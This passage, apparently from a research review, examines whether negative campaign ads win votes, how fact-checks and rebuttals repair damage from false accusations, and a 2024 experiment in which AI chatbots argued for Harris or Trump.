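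The average could also hide effects on particular voters or at particular times. Polarization Research Lab cites a 2011 study by Fridkin and Kenney for the view that attacks damage the target only among small groups of voters who are receptive to negativity, and a 2014 study by Krupnikov, which was about turnout, for the view that they do so only in certain periods. Pacific Standard's *Five Studies* describes a related finding that seeing attacks while still deciding whom to support may make people more likely to vote. The stage of the election may matter for persuasion too. In a large experiment in Southern California, negative ads lowered intended votes for the attacker in primaries (−0.14) and raised them in general elections (0.10).

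Lau and colleagues looked for many such differences and found almost none that held up, but several of the comparisons had too few findings to detect anything except a large difference. Nai argues that even experiments with a couple of thousand participants are too small when effects depend on the voter, the candidate and the type of attack. For example, Nai and Maier (2020), in *Is Negative Campaigning a Matter of Taste?*, ran two experiments with 1,408 and 1,081 Americans to see how reactions vary with personality. Nai reports that attacks were more likely to work on people who scored high in psychopathy. A campaign would need results from much larger samples to use this finding as a guide.

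### Who pays for the backlash

A candidate can try to avoid backlash by letting someone else attack. *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) cites experiments in which voters punished candidates less when an unfamiliar outside group ran the negative ad. It suggests that some groups re-form under a new name between elections for this reason. The 2007 analysis does not list sponsor type among its moderators, so its average may be a poor estimate for attacks by unfamiliar groups.

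But less backlash doesn't guarantee more votes. *Going Negative Online?* (2019) describes a comparison of neighboring media markets in Senate races. Candidates' own attacks raised their vote share, while ads from political action committees were significantly less effective. Voters may trust a charge less when they don't know who is making it.

### Why zero on average leaves room for attacks that work

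The average effect on actual votes is −0.04 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03. In an evenly split race, 0.02 standard deviations is roughly 1 percentage point of the vote. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1 point for attacking instead of staying positive, a range that includes effects larger than the winning margin in many elections.

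The individual results also vary widely. In one experiment led by Lynda Lee Kaid, a scholar of political advertising, a negative ad beat a positive one by 1.77 on intended vote. In another, positive ads about a candidate's image won by 2.40. Lau and colleagues note that the consultants behind the 2004 Swift Boat Veterans ads, which many people credit with damaging Kerry, also made an ad for the 2005 New Jersey governor's race. In it, the Democrat's former wife criticized him. The ad backfired, and a close election became a runaway victory for him.

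If campaigns could tell good attacks from bad ones in advance, the average would matter much less to them. Suppose half of all attacks beat a promotion by 4 points and half lose to it by 4, so the average difference is zero. A campaign whose tests pick the right ad three times out of four would gain 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points per attack. It could test its promotions too, so testing favors attackers only if attacks vary more in quality or are easier to improve. Lau and colleagues suspect that attacks are easier to improve, because most candidates have one or two general positive themes but try out many different attacks with small groups of voters.

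A language model makes that kind of tailoring easy, but these meta-analyses don't measure how well it works. They include only studies collected by 2006, before generative AI, so their results describe ads that people wrote and that voters could not reply to. They do provide a human baseline for measuring what AI adds. On the fully corrected averages, with the 20-point standard deviation used above, an attack lowers support for its sponsor by about 4.2 points and for its target by about 2.8. The net attack advantage is therefore about −1.4 points, though combining different studies makes this figure less reliable. If AI made attacks seem fairer and so halved the sponsor's loss to 2.1 points, the advantage would become +0.7 points, even with no extra damage to the target.

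## Campaign ads compared by tone since 2007

The 2007 meta-analysis found that attacking gained no votes on average, but much of its evidence came from small experiments, many with invented candidates. Political scientists have since tested hundreds of real ads on large samples during live campaigns and found little consistent difference between attack ads and promotional ads. Some studies of election results, however, find that negative ads win more votes.

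### One extra ad in the 2016 presidential race

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran experiments in 29 weeks between March and November 2016. In each week, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch current campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. In total, they tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

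The average ad moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 5 in 100 viewers changing their rating by one step. Its effect on voting intention, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant. By comparison, the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' study moved opinion on an immigration policy by about 20 points.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that attacks and promotions work about equally well, which fits their results for candidate ratings better than their results for votes. Attacks were less effective than promotions on ratings by 0.017 scale points (standard error 0.046), but more effective on voting intention by 2.8 percentage points (standard error 1.6). The 95 percent confidence interval for votes runs from −0.3 to 5.9 points, so the true attack advantage could be zero or several times the effect of an average ad.

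The study randomized who saw an ad, but not which ads were attacks. According to the team's later *Errata*, 24 of the 49 ads attacked Donald Trump and only three promoted him. Comparing attacks with promotions therefore partly means comparing ads about Trump with ads about other candidates. The ratings also covered only the candidate an ad was about, so they provide little evidence about backlash.

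### Campaigns' own tests

Campaigns now run many such experiments themselves. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 of them, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned the tests from Swayable, an ad-testing company, in 2018 and 2020. The researchers had every test of a video ad for or against a candidate, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

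Participants watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. When a survey asked about both candidates, the researchers combined the answers, so their measure captures some of the backlash that the 2016 study missed. Student assistants rated the tone of each ad. The study's *Online Appendix* compares positive and contrast ads with negative ones. In this table, the effects on voting intention are in percentage points, and a negative difference means negative ads did better.

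| Races | Average effect of an ad | Positive minus negative | Contrast minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Neither negative nor contrast ads were consistently better or worse than positive ads across the three groups. Negative ads did better than positive ones in 2018, though the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be zero, and they did slightly worse in 2020. Contrast ads did best in the 2020 presidential race and worst in the other races that year. When the researchers combined all three groups, positive ads were 0.2 points ahead on votes and 0.1 points behind on candidate ratings.

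An ad's tone is a poor predictor of how well it will work, but some ads do work better than others. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect. In the 2020 presidential race, an ad one standard deviation above average shifted support by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 for an ad one standard deviation below.

People are bad at predicting which ads will work better. *What Persuades Voters?*, Swayable's report on a larger set of its 2020 tests, found a correlation of 0 to 0.1 between trained students' predictions and the measured effects. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise campaigns to test their ads, and estimate that testing is worth over 10 percent of a media budget. In their simulations, testing wins about 1,600 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million and about 15,200 for one with $5 million. AI could make it cheaper to produce versions to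 test, but on these figures the richer campaign would gain more, whichever tone it chose.

Swayable, which sells ad testing, interprets the results as more favorable to attacks. It reports "emerging, suggestive evidence" that clear, sharp criticism of the right may persuade better, and that ads about corruption did better than average. But only three of the 43 issues it tested had significantly larger effects, and about two would be expected by chance.

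The archive also contains no Republican ads, and its ads differed in much more than tone. Campaigns may have attacked only when they had good material, which would make attacks look more effective than they would be for a campaign without such material.

### Advertising and real votes

Election results reflect repeated ads and everything voters heard afterward, but researchers can't measure the effect of attack ads just by comparing places that had many with places that had few. Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, so the amount of advertising depends partly on how people were already going to vote.

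In *A Border Strategy Analysis of Ad Source and Message Tone*, Wang, Lewis and Schweidel (2018) avoid this problem by comparing neighboring counties. Campaigns buy television ads by media market, a group of counties that receive the same stations. Two similar counties on either side of a market border can therefore see very different amounts of advertising. Border counties usually hold a small part of a market's population, so campaigns have little reason to plan their spending around them.

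The researchers used this method to compare media markets in two-party Senate races in 2010 and 2012. Candidates' own attacks raised their vote share, while attacks from political action committees had a smaller effect. Positive ads were also less effective than candidates' attacks, according to *Does negative political advertising actually work?* (2018), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

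The comparison assumes that, if the ads had been the same, the neighboring counties would have voted alike or differed in the same way as before. That assumption could be wrong if the two markets also had different local news or if one campaign had more volunteers on one side of the border. Separating the effects of attack ads from those of promotional ads is even harder, because a market that gets many of one often gets many of the other.

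Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem when they studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections in *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice*. They built a statistical model of whether people voted and whom they voted for. According to Business Insider's *The negative or positive tone of political ads*, their data covered ads in 75 media markets from September to November. They assume that the differences in advertising that remain after their statistical adjustments don't reflect how voters already leaned, which no one can check directly.

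In their results, negative ads did more to shift vote shares between the candidates, while positive ads raised turnout. In their simulations, tone alone could change the outcome of a close election. The better choice of tone depends on how evenly a place is divided. Suppose Whitlock wins 70 percent of the vote in a town and Reyes wins the rest. A positive ad that brings out 1,000 more voters, split the same way, gives Whitlock 700 votes and Reyes 300, which adds 400 to Whitlock's margin. A negative ad that moves 150 people from Reyes to Whitlock adds 300. In an evenly divided town, the positive ad adds nothing to the margin and the negative ad still adds 300.

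Estimates for presidential primaries also favor attack. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, calculate the effect of 1,000 gross rating points of advertising (about ten viewings per person on average) in the 2000 Democratic race between Al Gore and Bill Bradley. Positive ads would have moved vote share by about 1.5 points and attack ads by about 2.5. Because only two candidates were running, these figures account for any votes the attacker lost to backlash.

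### When a third candidate gains

In a two-person race, a voter who turns against both candidates can only stay home or choose the less disliked one. A third candidate gives that voter another option, which may be why a third candidate gained in the Italian mayoral race where Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari ran their field experiment.

The same researchers also ran a survey experiment about a fictional three-candidate mayoral race, without party loyalties or tactical voting. When one candidate attacked another, the attack didn't hurt the target, but participants judged the attacker less cooperative and more extreme. The third candidate gained most of the support the attacker lost.

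Suppose a third candidate, Nina Falk, joins the race for county executive. Whitlock's clinic attack takes 3 points from Reyes, with 1 going to Whitlock and 2 to Falk. Whitlock also loses 2 points to Falk because some voters dislike the attack.

| Candidate | Before the attack | Change | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes (target) | 36 | −3 | 33 |
| Whitlock (sponsor) | 34 | +1 − 2 = −1 | 33 |
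| Falk | 30 | +2 + 2 = +4 | 34 |

The net effect is −1 − (−3) = 2, so Whitlock is now level with Reyes, but Falk, who attacked nobody, wins. In a race with more than two candidates, an attack can therefore look successful in an experiment that measures only the sponsor and the target, even though the sponsor loses the election. In the United States, this matters most in primaries, which often have several serious candidates.

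### Policy attacks and personal attacks

None of the American studies randomly changed the tone of an otherwise identical ad. *Personal attacks or policy debates?* (Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues, 2025) came closer with an experiment on 1,664 people in Britain. Participants saw leaflets from two fictional candidates for Parliament, one Labour and one Conservative. The sitting member's leaflet was neutral. The challenger's leaflet always contained the same praise of the challenger, and in some versions it also criticized the opponent's policies, personal background or both.

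The policy attacks did not change opinion of either candidate. Leaflets with personal attacks lowered opinion of the challenger, and opinion of the target rose. The backlash came mainly from people who supported neither major party, the voters a challenger most needs.

These personal attacks, mild by American standards, presented the opponent as an out-of-touch career politician with an elite education and no local ties. In a follow-up survey of 300 people, respondents thought less of candidates with such backgrounds, so the attacks targeted a real weakness. But respondents also disliked candidates who brought up an opponent's background, and they considered the subject uncivil and irrelevant to their vote.

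The positive material in a contrast message is supposed to protect its sponsor, but it did not do so here. The experiment may understate how much attacks can hurt a target. When the challenger's leaflet contained no attack, participants rated the target 3.55 out of 10 on average and the challenger 5.15, so the target had less room to fall.

The policy result is less encouraging for attackers than the result of Shapiro and Rieger's radio experiment, in which attacks on issues left the sponsor ahead. The British criticisms may have been too weak to matter because they concerned local issues such as housing, on which the candidates broadly agreed. Whether an attack is purely personal also depends on the charge. Where a candidate went to university has little to do with the job, but corruption is both a personal failing and a reason to expect bad government. An evaluation that counts both charges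 as "personal attacks" could average one that backfires with one that works.

### Why surveys and election results might disagree

The effects measured in surveys may fade before election day. If every ad lost the same proportion of its effect, the ranking of attacks and promotions would stay the same. An attack advantage could emerge after the survey only if the effects of attacks lasted longer than those of promotions, or if the backlash against the attacker faded faster than the damage to the target. Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether some ads' effects last longer than others'.

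Studies that measure votes can also find small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized field experiment with ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on precinct-level Democratic vote share. This makes a large hidden effect of advertising in general less likely, but it leaves open whether an ad's tone changes its effect.

Repetition is a better explanation. The difference of about 1 point between attacks and promotions in the 2000 primary comes from about ten viewings, or roughly 0.1 points per viewing. The 2016 experiments, with a standard error of 1.6 points, could not have detected an effect that small. But the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of viewings, and it may even reverse, since people in earlier laboratory studies turned against an attacker after several ads. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference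 between battleground states, where people see far more ads, and other states. This suggests that one more ad has about the same effect however many ads people have already seen, though they did not compare tones this way.

Turnout could explain part of the gap. An attack that persuades some of Reyes's supporters to stay home raises Whitlock's share of the vote without changing which candidate anyone prefers, so a question about preference would not detect it. The 2007 meta-analysis found almost no average effect of negative campaigning on turnout, which counts against this explanation. Turnout also doesn't explain the presidential results of Gordon and colleagues, who modeled it separately from the choice of candidate and still found an attack advantage in that choice.

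Who pays for an ad may matter more. If candidates' attacks work and outside groups' attacks mostly don't, a study that pools them will underestimate the effect of candidates' attacks. In the 2016 experiments, ads from outside groups moved voting intention by 2.3 points less than candidates' ads, with a standard error of 1.3. The difference is in the same direction as in the Senate study, though it could be chance. The estimated attack advantage of 2.8 points adjusts for the type of sponsor, so the 2016 results on voting intention are closer to the studies of election results than the paper's conclusion suggests.

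The results for presidential elections are the hardest to reconcile. Gordon and colleagues find that negative ads moved vote shares more in 2000 and 2004, while in the 2020 tests positive ads did slightly better and contrast ads did better still. The 2020 tests included only ads for Joe Biden or against Trump. Nearly every voter already knew Trump, so attacks may have added little new information. Voters may also have changed in 16 years, or the earlier result may depend on the model's assumptions. For races below president, the 2018 tests lean toward attack, as the Senate study does, but the 2020 tests show no such advantage on votes. A campaign using this evidence to choose its tone could not tell which of these elections its own would resemble.

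## Rebuttals, fact-checks and the damage they leave

Most studies that compare attacks with promotions end before the target can reply. In a real campaign, Reyes would answer the clinic attack, and the local newspaper might too, so the attack's value to Whitlock depends on how much of its effect lasts after those replies. A reply can change both whether voters believe the charge and what they think of Reyes. Fact-checks are fairly good at correcting beliefs but much less reliable at restoring voters' opinion of a candidate.

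Psychologists call it the "continued influence effect" when false information still affects people's judgments after they learn it is false. They first studied it with stories about the causes of events such as a fire. In politics, it would mean a voter can accept Reyes's explanation of the merger and still like Reyes less than before.

### Belief echoes

Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, ran three experiments to test whether negative political information still affects attitudes after a correction has removed the false belief. This remaining effect is called a belief echo. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of the experiments. One group read a news article with a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. A second read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction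 completely removed belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than people who had read neither. Thorson found echoes even when the correction came immediately, and few real fact-checks appear that quickly.

Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), offers two explanations. In the first, which is emotional and largely unconscious, the negative information affects feelings about the candidate more than the correction does, as negativity bias would predict. In the second, a voter accepts that Reyes did not cut off any patients but consciously reasons that a politician who attracts such charges has probably done something else wrong. This reasoning was more common when the false claim fitted the person's existing political views, while emotional echoes appeared across party lines.

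Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured the effect with many more candidates. They invented 27, each based on a real politician who had been falsely accused of something such as bribery or sexual harassment. Participants saw two mock social media posts about each candidate. For a third of the candidates, the first post was an accusation and the second was a refutation in which a reputable news source explained how the false story had come about. For another third, a neutral post followed the accusation. For the rest, both posts were neutral.

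Candidates with refuted accusations got lower ratings than candidates whom nobody had accused. Right after reading, the gap was 0.56 standard deviations among 437 people in the first experiment and 0.50 among 517 in the second. It was about 0.27 half an hour later, and again after two days. (These standard deviations measure how much the gap varied from person to person, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the meta-analyses of attack ads.)

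The share of the damage that remains after a refutation is more useful to a campaign. Immediately after reading, a refuted accusation hurt a candidate about a quarter as much as an unrefuted one. After two days it hurt about 40 percent as much, although both effects had become much smaller. With 27 candidates to remember, participants may have forgotten who had faced which accusation. If Reyes lost 3 points to Whitlock's attack and the one-quarter ratio applied, a prompt and convincing refutation would reduce the loss to about 0.75 points.

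Poor memory for the refutation doesn't explain the remaining damage. The damage persisted when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases in which participants later recognized every post they had seen. But after two days, people remembered accusations better than neutral posts on the same subject, and refutations had no such advantage.

Other experiments have found no lingering effect. Cohen and colleagues cite one in which a retraction completely reversed the harm from an accusation of immoral behavior, and a set of studies in which some people overcorrected in favor of the accused. Those experiments gave participants many details about one ordinary person, whereas Cohen and colleagues gave theirs two posts about each of many politicians. A voter who follows a single race closely may therefore discount a retracted accusation more fully than one who skims headlines about many candidates.

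False praise seems to work differently. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) found that discrediting positive information about a politician led to a "punishment effect" that hurt the politician. A dishonest campaign would then have a reason to prefer attack, because false praise hurts its own candidate if exposed, while an exposed false attack may still damage the opponent. An experiment that uses only accurate messages can't detect this advantage.

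The advantage disappears if voters punish the sponsor enough. In two further experiments for the dissertation, Thorson found that politicians who made false claims suffered for it. In the example above, the refuted attack leaves Reyes down 0.75 points, so Whitlock gains nothing if Whitlock also loses 0.75 points for being exposed.

### What the meta-analyses of corrections found

Average effects in research on corrections range from very large to almost zero, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much a correction achieved, by comparing people who saw it with people who saw only the false claim. Others measure how much of the claim's effect remains after a correction, by comparing people who saw both with people who never saw the claim.

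Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, used 52 comparisons with 6,878 participants to estimate how well corrections work and how much of the effect of false information persists despite them. False information had an initial effect of 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations. Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33, and the effect that persisted was 0.75 to 1.06, roughly a third of the original. Initial effects this large are plausible only when participants have little reason to doubt what they read, as with an invented news report. More of the effect persisted when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the claim. A voter who has spent a week arguing with neighbors about the clinics may therefore be harder to win back than one who saw the ad once.

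Estimates for politics are much smaller. A 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy put the average correlation between corrections and more accurate beliefs at 0.35 across all subjects and 0.15 for politics. With groups of equal size, these convert to about 0.75 and 0.30 standard deviations. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) covered only political misinformation and found nearly the same effect, 0.29 standard deviations, across 30 studies with 20,963 people. Fact-checks had weaker effects when they checked campaign statements, refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale", a graphic that rates how true a statement is.

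*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much a false claim still affects people after a correction. The average correlation was −0.05, or about 0.10 standard deviations, and was only just statistically significant. This effect is less than a seventh of the lowest figure in *Debunking*, although both papers compare corrected people with people who never saw the false claim.

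The difference probably reflects the claims and the people in each set of studies. A false claim that convinces nearly everyone leaves more false belief to correct than one that most people already doubt. People may also have heard real-world claims before or have a political reason to accept them. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports that corrections may be 60 percent less effective against real-world misinformation than against claims invented for a study. The evidence that political claims are harder to correct than others is less settled. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, describes mixed findings on whether health claims are easier to correct than political ones.

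Researchers also disagree about which studies belong in the same average. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found no significant overall effect of corrections on scientific misinformation, and Butler and colleagues objected that such corrections do work. Chan and Albarracin (2025) explain in *Reply to* that they had combined several research approaches, including debunking, belief perseverance and continued influence. Combining approaches can hide a correction's success, because a correction that removes three-quarters of an attack's effect looks effective when the comparison group saw only the attack, but ineffective when the comparison group saw nothing.

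Most of these averages concern belief in a claim. Experiments during real campaigns suggest that people's opinions of a candidate often don't change when their beliefs do, so 0.29 may be a poor estimate of how far a fact-check restores a candidate's rating.

### Fact-checks of real candidates

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports a 2016 test of fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump used to criticize Hillary Clinton. Trump had said in his convention speech that crime in America was rising. The researchers randomly assigned 4,186 people in two samples to an article about birdwatching, an article about Trump's claims, or one of three versions of the second article that added a fact-check with FBI statistics. In two of those three versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputed the statistics.

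The fact-check changed beliefs on both sides. In one sample, Trump supporters who saw no correction rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a larger increase. Those who saw the fact-check rated it at 3.31, even though Trump supporters considered the article less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check. When Manafort denied the statistics, the average was 3.62, so the denial seems to have undone about a third of the correction. A sponsor who disputes a fact-check can therefore preserve some of the false belief.

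Opinion of Trump did not change significantly among supporters of either candidate. Opinion of Clinton did not change either, but the uncorrected claim hadn't lowered it, so the fact-check had no damage to repair. The experiment is better evidence that people did not think less of Trump for making a misleading claim than that corrections fail to help the target of such a claim.

The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, before most participants could have read other fact-checks. The researchers showed 825 Trump and Clinton supporters Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of them also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. This fact-check made beliefs about unemployment more accurate by 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump supporters and 0.34 among Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters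 who had read it were less likely to think Trump had won the debate, but no less likely to vote for him.

A much larger project during the 2020 election found the same gap between belief and opinion. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people and 21 pieces of misinformation then circulating. False claims raised false beliefs by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and fact-checks then lowered them by 10.5. People who saw both were better informed than people who saw neither, presumably because some had already believed the claims. Yet the claims and the fact-checks each changed opinion of the person or group in the claim by less than half a point out of 100.

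These results seem to contradict Thorson's, but voters already knew the presidential candidates well, so one more charge hardly changed their opinions and could not leave a measurable belief echo. Belief echoes are probably more dangerous for a little-known local candidate like Reyes.

Fridkin, Kenney and Wintersieck found in a 2015 article that fact-checks of negative ads changed how accurate, useful and negative people considered an ad and how willing they were to accept its claims. Fact-checks that disputed an ad had more effect than ones that supported it. Polarization Research Lab cites the article as evidence that fact-checking effectively combats misleading attack ads. That fairly describes how people judged the ads, but a voter can dismiss an ad as unfair and still think a little less of its target.

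### How the target can answer

Reyes could simply deny the charge by saying "I never shut a clinic," or she could also explain that both clinics moved into a bigger building with the same doctors. Explanations generally work better. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations, which explain why a claim is wrong, reduce its influence more than bare retractions do, and that longer refutations seem to work better than shorter ones. An explanation also gives voters another account to replace the false story. However, detailed corrections in *Debunking* were also associated with more persistence of the false claim. Perhaps a long answer keeps the charge in people's minds, as Benoit feared, or people write the longest answers to the claims that are hardest to correct.

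A counterattack would try to lower Whitlock's rating instead of answering the clinic charge. In a two-candidate race, taking 2 points off Whitlock's rating helps Reyes as much as regaining 2 points. But Reyes, as the sponsor of an attack, would risk the same backlash. On the corrected averages from the 2007 meta-analysis, a counterattack would leave Reyes about 1.4 points further behind. Voters may be more forgiving of a candidate who is responding to an attack, which those averages don't measure. Accusing Whitlock of lying about the clinics might be the most promising option, because it would answer the charge and also try to lower Whitlock's rating.

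Reyes could also hope for a correction from the newspaper, which has no stake in the race, so voters have less reason to dismiss it than to dismiss Reyes. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better still when they come from whoever spread the false information, but Whitlock has no incentive to issue one. A fact-checker may also rule in the attacker's favor. Nyhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wintersieck in which a fact-check that judged a candidate honest improved people's opinion of the candidate's debate performance.

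Inoculation, or prebunking, is the only one of Reyes's options that starts before the attack. In the best-known campaign study, Pfau and Burgoon tested it during the 1986 Senate race in South Dakota. Voters who received messages raising and answering possible criticisms of their preferred candidate were later less susceptible to attacks.

More recent research provides little evidence about candidates. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies with 42,530 people, but the most common subjects were health and climate change. The studies measured how credible people found information and whether they would share it, and 35 of them did so immediately. Research on misinformation in general also suggests that refuting claims afterward works better than warning people beforehand. Prebunking also requires Reyes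 to guess which charge is coming, and it may spread the charge to voters who would never have heard it from Whitlock.

### Late corrections that few people see

In an experiment, everyone assigned to a correction receives it. In a campaign, many people who see an attack never see the reply. The share of the total damage that a correction repairs is

**Share repaired = share of exposed voters it reaches × share of the damage it repairs in each of them**

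Suppose 100,000 people see the clinic attack and rate Reyes 3 points lower on average. The newspaper's correction repairs 80 percent of the damage among people who read it, but only 30,000 of them do. Those readers still rate Reyes 0.6 points lower, and the other 70,000 still rate her 3 points lower. The average loss is now 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.28 points. An experiment in which everyone read the correction would show it repairing 80 percent of the damage, but here it repairs 24 percent because most people never read it.

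| Damage repaired per reader | Exposed voters reached | Total damage repaired | Average loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 2.28 points |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 2.10 points |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 1.56 points |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 2.10 points |

Doubling a correction's audience would help more than making the correction perfect. A mediocre correction that reached 60 percent of the exposed voters would do as much good as a perfect one that reached 30 percent. The same applies to corrections of deepfakes and to AI-written corrections.

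The calculation assumes that the correction reaches a typical sample of the people who saw the attack. If the people who read the correction are mostly loyal Reyes supporters who never believed the charge, it will undo even less of the damage.

Real audiences for fact-checks can be small. Coppock, Gross and colleagues chose fact-checks that drew relatively high traffic on the website of the nonpartisan fact-checking organization PolitiFact. Over eight weeks, fact-checks of claims that suited Republicans averaged 138,971 page views, and those of claims that suited Democrats averaged 45,123. In an election with more than 150 million voters, even the larger number is less than one view per 1,000 voters. Page views leave out people who saw the correction on Facebook or in the news, so the true reach was higher, but they include people who left without reading it. Fact-checks worked best on the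 people who spent the most time on them, and they take more time than the short, simple claims they answer.

A delayed correction repairs less of the damage. If a quarter of the people who saw the clinic attack vote before the correction comes out, it can repair only 0.75 × 24 = 18 percent of the damage in time. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also tend to be less effective after a delay and against claims that people have heard several times.

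Faster fact-checks may be less trusted. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies of fact-checking on social media, concludes that professionals are generally more trusted but often slow. Notes written by ordinary users appear sooner and can cover more posts. Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with such notes in 2025.

Corrections fade as well. In the 2020 experiments, their effect on beliefs was 66 percent of its original size after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. This would favor the attacker only if the attack's own effect lasted longer. The researchers couldn't test that because they showed the fact-check to everyone who had seen a false claim, which they considered an ethical requirement.

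### Attacks that are true or that nobody can check

Research on corrections deals almost entirely with false claims, so it is of limited use to Reyes. Many attacks are accurate, and others are opinions or predictions. Thorson and Stohler give the example of a claim that Hillary Clinton's "true beliefs" about abortion differed from her public statements, a claim almost nobody can judge. If Whitlock had said that Reyes doesn't care about rural patients, the newspaper would have had nothing to correct.

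Whitlock's actual charge is in between. Reyes did vote to close two clinic buildings, but the ad implies that patients lost their care. Fact-checkers do address such implications. Nyhan and colleagues point out that Trump spoke of an "epidemic" of violent crime in his convention speech without directly saying that crime had risen, and fact-checkers responded to what listeners were likely to infer. But a careful newspaper might rate the clinic ad "half true", and fact-checks that refute only part of a claim change beliefs less. Attackers can therefore partly protect themselves by keeping their literal words accurate.

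If an attack is wholly true, Reyes can only justify the vote, apologize or change the subject. These replies try to change how voters judge a fact without disputing it, so estimates of how well corrections work don't apply to them. They will probably repair less of the damage, because a voter who accepts the charge has a good reason to keep holding it against Reyes. Cohen and colleagues' refutations removed three-quarters of the damage, but that figure is better read as what a target can achieve against a provably false accusation than as the usual result of a rebuttal.

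A true attack has the disadvantage that its sponsor can use only what is in the target's record. Whitlock would have to invent a bribe to accuse Reyes of taking one, but the invented charge might do far more initial damage than the clinic vote. If it took 12 points from Reyes and a refutation removed three-quarters of that loss among everyone who saw the charge, Reyes would still be down 3 points, the same loss the clinic attack causes when Reyes never answers it.

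## Chatbots that argued for one candidate over another

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections while promoting one candidate and criticizing the other. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested such conversations in three national elections and one state ballot measure in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Their chatbots clearly changed people's preferences. But the researchers did not randomly vary whether a chatbot attacked or promoted, so the experiments show much more about AI persuasion in general than about whether attacking works better than promoting.

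### The US experiment

In late August and early September 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans through two online survey platforms. Each person rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, and separately to discuss either policy or the candidates' personal characteristics. Participants picked the policy issue or trait that mattered most to them, such as immigration or integrity, from a list of 19 and wrote down how they saw the candidates on it.

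The chatbot received these answers before the conversation began. It was instructed to explain why its candidate was better in a way that was "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", to highlight that candidate's strengths and to counter opposing arguments. It also had to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and give the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay home. It could use internet searches. The conversation consisted of three rounds of messages and took about eight minutes.

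Afterward, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Because the chatbots pushed in opposite directions, each moved the average participant by about 1.4 points if both worked equally well. People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters, most of whom were already at or near the end of the scale. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 after conversations with the pro-Trump one.

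Harris supporters became 2.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and Trump supporters 2.6 points. The reasons to stay home had no detectable effect on opponents. This is weak evidence against an attacker being able to use AI to keep the target's supporters from voting. But the chatbot was promoting a candidate to the same people it was urging not to vote. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for *Nature*, warned in the published reviews that this could send a mixed message.

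The researchers questioned 1,936 of the participants again an average of 41 days later. They estimate that about a third of the initial change in preference remained, which would leave a gap of about 1 point. This estimate compares each person's change right after the conversation with their change at the follow-up, so it could include people who changed their minds for other reasons, such as having just spent several minutes writing about the election. A direct comparison of the two chatbots' groups suggests that 26 percent of the effect remained, but that gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

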